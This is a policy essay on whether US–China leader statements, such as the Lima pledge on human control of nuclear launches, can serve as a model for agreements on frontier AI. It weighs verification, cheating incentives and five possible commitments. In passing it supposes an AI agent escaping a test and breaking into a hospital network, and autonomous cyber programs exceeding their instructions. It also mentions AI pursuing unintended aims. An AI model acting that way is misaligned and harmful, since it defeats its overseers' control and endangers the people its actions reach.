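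A public statement is a good way to make a belief mutual. Suppose Beijing believes that Washington is restrained but fears that Washington distrusts China and is preparing to automate in response. A private assurance might not remove that fear, because each side could still wonder what the other had understood. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) studied how people judge such situations. In one experiment, participants watched videos in which two people learned of the same event, then judged a very long chain of "she knows that he knows". About 90% of participants accepted the chain when the two had witnessed the event together, compared with 17.5% when each had seen it privately.

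Those participants were judging scenes such as two security guards seeing a coffee spill, so the result applies to governments only loosely. The Lima meeting made it mutual knowledge that both presidents had affirmed the sentence, but not that both meant it. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't achieve even that, because only American officials have described it. De Freitas and colleagues also found that people sometimes assume shared knowledge that isn't there. American officials could easily make this mistake if they expect China to feel bound by Bessent's words.

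The evidence on whether restating a policy prevents drift is mixed. The best example of a statement that became binding is the 1994 promises between China and Russia on targeting and first use, which they wrote into a treaty seven years later. But the 1982 communiqué on Taiwan did not stop American arms sales, and China's 2025 white paper moved away from the wording of the Lima statement after a year. American policy has stayed closer to human control under Trump, but his officials cited earlier American promises rather than Lima, so they would probably have taken the same position without it.

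No known case shows an official winning an internal argument by citing one of these pledges. A pledge would probably have more effect in China, where no published rule on nuclear automation is known and an officer who proposed automation would have to contradict Xi, but outsiders wouldn't hear about that argument. In the United States, Biden's directives already gave opponents of automation something stronger to cite. An official defending the Shenzhen understanding would have less support to cite, and a colleague could reply with Trump's statement, quoted by VOA, opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

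Sullivan claims a broader benefit, writing in Mint that the Lima statement showed the two countries could manage risks together "even as they compete vigorously for AI leadership". The statement does show that this was possible once, but it didn't keep the two governments talking, and their official AI channel soon lapsed.

The table suggests that promises work better when each side can see the other's breaches and the two meet regularly to complain about them. But the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described affects this comparison too. Governments tend to set up reviews for problems they already want to solve, as both navies did in 1972. Adding a yearly meeting to the Lima statement would not by itself give either government a reason to answer the other's questions.

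### What an easy promise can cost

A government may trust a promise it shouldn't. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 Anglo-German naval accord, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's. Hitler signed it without intending to keep it, and his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted in 1940 that Germany had kept its enemies in the dark while it armed. In the worked example, a government that relies on its rival's signature still has a 21% chance of showing restraint when its rival does not.

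The Lima statement probably poses little danger of misleading military planners, because neither country is known to have relaxed its precautions in response. The public is easier to mislead, as Clinton's repeated claims about Russian missiles showed. A reader who saw only Rediff's title would think that two presidents had settled the problem of military AI.

An easy promise can also take the place of a harder one, such as a promise about warning systems. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if an unreliable warning system is the underlying problem, cheap talk can't solve it. The Lima statement may not have displaced anything, though. No public evidence suggests that China was ready to discuss its warning systems in 2024, so the realistic alternative may have been no statement at all. The cyber pledge more visibly displaced other action, because Obama held back sanctions that he might otherwise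 have imposed.

A public promise that fails may leave relations worse than if nobody had made it. In the model by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, private reassurance lowers the chance of a conflict without making one last longer. If attempts sometimes become public, a known success can lead to lasting peace, but a known failure can make each side's successors more suspicious and prolong the conflict. The 2015 cyber pledge carried this risk because investigators could find evidence of a breach, and in 2018 the United States accused China of breaking it.

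Restating existing policy also lets leaders claim credit without changing anything. Bessent counted the Shenzhen understanding among the main achievements of the trip, according to the news site AsiaOne, although neither government had explained how it would work. Reporters could ask him which military order, budget or deadline has changed because of it.

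## Whether frontier AI agreements can follow this model

The United States and China have made no commitment on frontier AI as short and specific as their Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to talk and to set up an incident channel, and Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding as being about military decisions. Researchers and former officials have suggested many commitments the two governments could make next. Many of them would build on Lima, while others doubt that a similar statement can do much about a technology that companies develop and sell.

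### The case for starting with two leaders

A bilateral agreement only has to satisfy two governments, whereas in Geneva a few objections were enough to weaken the text on autonomous weapons. Jake Sullivan, writing in Mint, called the United States and China the world's only AI superpowers. Their governments have authority over the most important AI companies, so a rule that both kept would probably cover most frontier models even if no other country joined.

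The Lima sentence also shows that governments can write a rule without defining AI. It reserves one decision for humans, so it will still make sense when today's models are obsolete. Once two governments have agreed on wording, their officials can start from it in later talks.

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Erica Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks that both governments want to win the AI race, but neither wants it to cause an accidental war. By her account, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. She supports the September dialogue and incident channel as a way to make such accidents less likely.

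Perry World House has started a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that China, the United States and the other nuclear powers might all accept. Its researchers argue that worry about AI has created political momentum that traditional arms control has lost. Apart from a point about building on public commercial standards, the project's opening paper mostly suggests where to look for such measures and proposes few specific ones.

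Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai are much more specific. They take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and they published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), shortly before the September summit. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, they recommended:

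- Only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure (Sisson).
- AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems (Jiang).
- Energy, finance, healthcare and other critical infrastructure should have special protection (Jiang).
- The two countries should share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words for different amounts of automation (Jiang).
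- A military hotline should let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation (Jiang).

Neither government has publicly endorsed the list. Other proposals would extend the Lima sentence. Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi bring in the other nuclear powers and tell their officials to work out implementation and verification. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) proposed that experts from both governments decide what human control means in practice, and that the talks also cover conventional weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had already recommended an official dialogue on military uses of AI.

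### Objections and replies

People who want verification before any commitment can cite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty largely restated its existing policy. The Soviet Union also joined, then secretly expanded its programme for years.

Soviet leaders cheated because they thought germ weapons were worth having. Hardly anyone thinks that about a computer that can launch nuclear weapons by itself, so holding out for inspections in Lima would probably have prevented the statement and gained little. Frontier AI is clearly worth having, so the case for checks is much stronger. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 opinion column in The Korea Times, rejects both trust and a package deal. It proposes that each side see enough of the other's fears and safety work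 to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. This would need no inspectors, but each government would still choose what to show.

A bilateral promise also leaves out other states. Supporters of binding multilateral rules, such as António Guterres and Stop Killer Robots in the debate on autonomous weapons, want the states that would suffer the consequences to have a say. MacCarthy and Schonander argue in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* that successful bilateral work could grow into a wider framework, though they would limit it to technical risk management. This expansion would be slow and would give other states little influence over the original terms. China may also want more than a bilateral arrangement, since it has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

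Private developers complicate frontier AI agreements. According to Lawfare, many of the best-known Cold War confidence-building measures involved only governments, while private laboratories develop most frontier AI. Each government can pass laws for its own companies, but a president's promise would then depend on those laws. In the United States, a strict rule might need a vote in Congress, which informal agreements are designed to avoid.

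The arrangement also depends on the two leaders personally. The AI channel that Biden's officials opened did not continue after the change of president, and Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, lists several other US–China contacts that political crises interrupted. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two countries to form "a habit of talking" before they need it. This should help in Washington, where career officials can continue a series of meetings under a new president. It may help less in Beijing, where Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the system wants to communicate with the United States in a crisis until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Regular meetings wouldn't change that, though Xi could authorise certain messages in advance.

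Another complaint is that such pledges avoid the most important issues. Biden and Xi ruled out something that neither was planning to do and did not address the warning systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards for human authority over a launch to be meaningful. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), call China's agreement in Lima "a valuable first step" and say that much work remains. That is a fair reply if further steps follow, but two years after Lima the two governments had not announced one on nuclear command. Lonergan concedes that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself.

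Restating a policy can also weaken a government's bargaining position. In July 2024, four months before Lima, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* explained that a promise on nuclear command had never appealed much to Beijing because Washington had already made it alone. The US therefore seemed to be coaxing China into the same commitment without offering anything new. Neither country has conceded much yet on frontier AI, so both still have something to trade.

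Some people in Washington object to almost any restraint because they think it would help China. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models (large general-purpose models) and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it catches up (NIPP, 2026). The institute also calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, since the real competition is over computing power, chip factories and skilled people. This is a good argument against caps but a weak one against a duty to report accidents or a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, since neither would slow research much.

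Beijing has the opposite fear. According to The Korea Times, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technological rise. The same limit can't put each country behind the other, so at least one side must be wrong about its effect, but both could still refuse to sign.

### What changes outside nuclear command

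In Lima, the two presidents made a promise about forces they commanded, but a promise about frontier AI would depend on several competing companies in each country, some of which might not be told about it in advance. Participants in a March 2026 workshop described by FAS (2026) saw similarities between AI and nuclear weapons, including the risk of an arms race, but concluded that the two technologies differ so fundamentally that AI needs new frameworks for managing risk.

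AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons. Sullivan said that negotiators on nuclear weapons "basically knew what you were dealing with", because a new warhead or missile was a variation on an old one. An AI developer can release a better model within months, and experts disagree widely about what models will be able to do in a few years. A rule that names a particular model or level of computing power could be out of date before officials finalize it.

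Frontier models are also commercial products, whereas no company profits from automating a nuclear launch. A government that restricts frontier models reduces the danger but also loses some of the economic benefit.

The main obstacle is that the two governments currently exercise little restraint in AI that an agreement could restate. Both want to lead in AI and are trying to build it faster. The nearest equivalent to the Lima sentence would be a promise about something neither wants to happen, such as a terrorist using a model to develop a disease. Sullivan lists several such shared dangers, including attacks on infrastructure by non-state groups and an AI system that pursues aims its makers never intended. These give Washington and Beijing a common interest that they often lacked in nuclear arms control, where each was mainly afraid of the other. But a promise to avoid these disasters wouldn't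 specify what AI companies have to do, and commitments that did would be much deeper.

### Whether armies adopt AI slowly enough

In response to the worry about speed, Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly because they have to write doctrine, train people and change routines.

The claim holds up fairly well for nuclear command. Scharre and Depp report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on uses such as protecting command networks from hackers. The command system has about 250 separate parts, many of them old, so it is hard to change quickly even if a government wants to.

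It is weaker for conventional war. The same two experts say the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran, and CNAS mentions the use of AI in planning and targeting strikes in the Middle East and Ukraine. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He may have been exaggerating, but the examples suggest armies can adopt planning software much faster than they can rebuild a nuclear command system.

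Adoption may also speed up after a slow start. An army might spend five years connecting a planning system to its networks and approving it for use, then replace the model inside it in an afternoon. The new model might behave quite differently even though nothing else had changed. Negotiators could deal with this by writing rules about what a system may do, as Biden and Xi did, rather than which model it contains.

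The argument hardly applies outside the armed forces. A company's AI agent can escape from a test and break into a hospital's network even if no army has adopted it. Companies can also use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it.

### Five commitments compared

The table lists five possible commitments roughly in order of depth, starting with the one that would change the least. The order of the middle three depends on how strictly the governments write them.

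| Commitment | Does it restate present policy? | Would the rival see a breach? | Who must comply? | What would each side give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the other side of AI incidents | Partly, since both agreed to a channel | Only if it traced the incident itself | Companies and governments | Some secrecy and some pride |
| No autonomous attack on nuclear command systems | Not explicitly | It might see the attack, but not whether a human ordered it | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Some speed in cyber operations |
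| Protect model weights from theft | Partly, through the 2015 cyber pledge | Sometimes, on the victim's computers | Intelligence agencies and companies | A source of intelligence, and money for security |
| Test models before deployment | Partly, though practice varies | Partly, if developers publish results | Companies and regulators | Time, and perhaps secrets about what models can do |
| Limit automated AI development | No | Probably not without access to data centres | Companies and government laboratories | Possibly the lead in AI |

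**Notifying AI incidents.** According to EconoTimes, Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. That would not require either side to send them, so a government could keep quiet whenever a warning would embarrass it, which is when the other side most needs one. A duty to warn would be a somewhat deeper commitment, because each government would have to require its companies to report incidents to it. Notification is the easiest of the five to agree on because neither country would have to slow its research. But a government could easily neglect it, since the other may never learn about an incident that stayed inside a company.

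A rule against **autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems** is the closest to Lima in form. It specifies what a human must decide, concerns forces the two leaders control, and doesn't require a definition of a frontier model. The Shenzhen understanding may already cover the most serious attacks, if Bessent described it correctly. Sisson's reason for the rule is that an autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an attack that was ordered.

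The rule would still let a general order such an attack, which could be just as dangerous. A promise not to attack nuclear command systems at all would be safer, but both countries might resist it because they would want that option in a war. An attacker might also not know whether a network serves nuclear forces, conventional forces or both. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack. To prevent this, the two governments would have to let programs block intruders but require a person's approval before a program strikes back at an intruder's network.

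**Protecting model weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A promise not to steal them would overlap with the 2015 cyber pledge, but that pledge covers only theft for commercial advantage, and Kimmel points out that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". A spy agency could plausibly say it took a model for national security, because the model has military uses.

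Dropping the condition about intent would close this gap, but it would also bar American agencies from stealing Chinese models. The United States would benefit more, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so American companies have more to lose from theft. Under a more balanced version, each government would make its companies guard their most dangerous models against criminals and terrorists. Both countries would gain, since a stolen model could harm either of them, but neither could easily check the other's security until a leak occurred.

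**Testing before deployment.** Both governments favour testing in some form. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, says the Trump administration promoted evaluations of frontier models in an executive order and a presidential memorandum of June 2026. Xi devoted one of the four main parts of a speech in July to AI safety. But only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times.

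That figure provides a rare opportunity to measure depth. If both governments promised that every leading developer would publish safety results with each major release, at least five Chinese companies would have to change what they do, and anyone could count how many did. But a company could publish the results of easy tests, and outsiders would not see the tests of a model it used only internally. MacCarthy and Schonander would start smaller, with the two sides exchanging testing methods and experience with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) without any binding commitment. They would also keep export controls and access to advanced American models out of the talks. Officials could do this now, and each side would learn something about how seriously the other takes the problem.

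**Limiting automated AI development.** Developers already use AI models to write code and run experiments for the next models. If models took over most of that work, AI could advance much faster than people can supervise. Kimmel discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He doubts that China would agree, because it might see the deal as a covert way to contain it and is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. He compares this with China's nuclear policy, where the country appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating while it is behind.

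A statement alone would be too weak here. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is eight months ahead, both countries promise not to automate AI research, and automation would double the pace of progress. If China secretly broke the promise for a year, it would make two years' progress while the United States made one, and would end up four months ahead. If inspectors caught the breach after two months, China would have gained only two months and still be six months behind. The United States could gain just as much by cheating. Each government would have a strong reason to cheat, and to suspect the other of cheating, unless somebody could detect a breach quickly.

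### Where the model stops working

A short promise between two leaders can work without checks when neither side gains much from breaking it and both control the people who have to keep it. Commitments on notification and nuclear command systems come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. It is doubtful that a commitment to protect model weights would, since a stolen model is valuable and spies work in secret.

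Washington and Beijing could promise in a narrow statement that companies will test their models, and perhaps publish the results, because this would require little sacrifice. A promise to hold back models that fail would be harder to keep, since a company could lose a large market and a government could fall behind its rival. Each government would also have to believe the other's test results, and officials can't tell from a readout whether a laboratory in another country has secretly used a model that failed. The two countries would therefore need agreed tests, domestic laws and some access to each other's companies, which amounts to a detailed agreement with verification.

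Limits on automated AI development would need much more than a statement, partly because of what the two governments believe. If both became convinced that an uncontrolled AI system would harm its maker as much as anyone else, they would see automating AI research more as they see automating a nuclear launch, and they would have much less reason to cheat. A statement might then be enough to reassure them, though a government that was only partly convinced would still want inspections. Neither government's policy in 2026 suggests that it believes this.

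### From a statement to a deeper agreement

Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, the former officials whom ChinaTalk interviewed, treat the Lima sentence as a starting point. Kimmel suggests that the two governments choose one or two tractable subjects and perhaps give each a working group. With the rule on nuclear command systems, for example, the work could go like this:

1. Both governments publish the same sentence, that only a human may order an attack on the other's nuclear command systems.
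2. Officials go through hypothetical cases, such as a defensive program that strikes back, and write down which ones the sentence forbids.
3. Each government puts the rule into its military orders and shows the other an unclassified version.
4. Officers meet every year to discuss suspected breaches.
5. Each side demonstrates to the other's experts how one of its systems stops and waits for approval.

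The first four steps need no inspectors. The demonstration would be a modest check, since it could show that a system can wait for a person but not that it always does.

Europe's military agreements developed in a similar way. In 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most of Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding text in which they promised to give notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections that no state could refuse. The following year, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Governments expanded these measures several more times, most recently in the Vienna Document of 2011.

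The Helsinki promise only partly explains the inspections, which came eleven years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and dropped the usual Soviet objections. But by then the governments had a decade of experience with notices and a conference already working on the subject, so they could act quickly. The Stockholm rules were still non-binding, which shows that an agreement can deepen without becoming a treaty. Russia's decision in 2023 to stop sharing data under the Vienna Document shows the weakness of non-binding rules.

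Talks on nuclear testing went differently. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, opens with the dispute between Washington and Moscow in early 1963 over how many inspections a complete test ban should allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three, and John F. Kennedy's negotiators wanted at least seven. That summer the two sides gave up on a complete ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance.

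The partial test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. Negotiators finished a complete ban only in 1996, and the United States and China signed it but have not ratified it.

An agreement on AI could easily take the same course. Accident notices and a rule on nuclear command systems would address dangers that both governments can recognise. Leaders could then present the problem as solved while companies automated their research out of sight. Regular meetings with an unfinished agenda, like those that followed Helsinki, would make this less likely. Washington and Beijing could begin by naming the officials responsible for AI and setting dates for them to meet through 2027. China's Foreign Ministry already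 handles AI in its arms control department, but in Washington responsibility is split among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.
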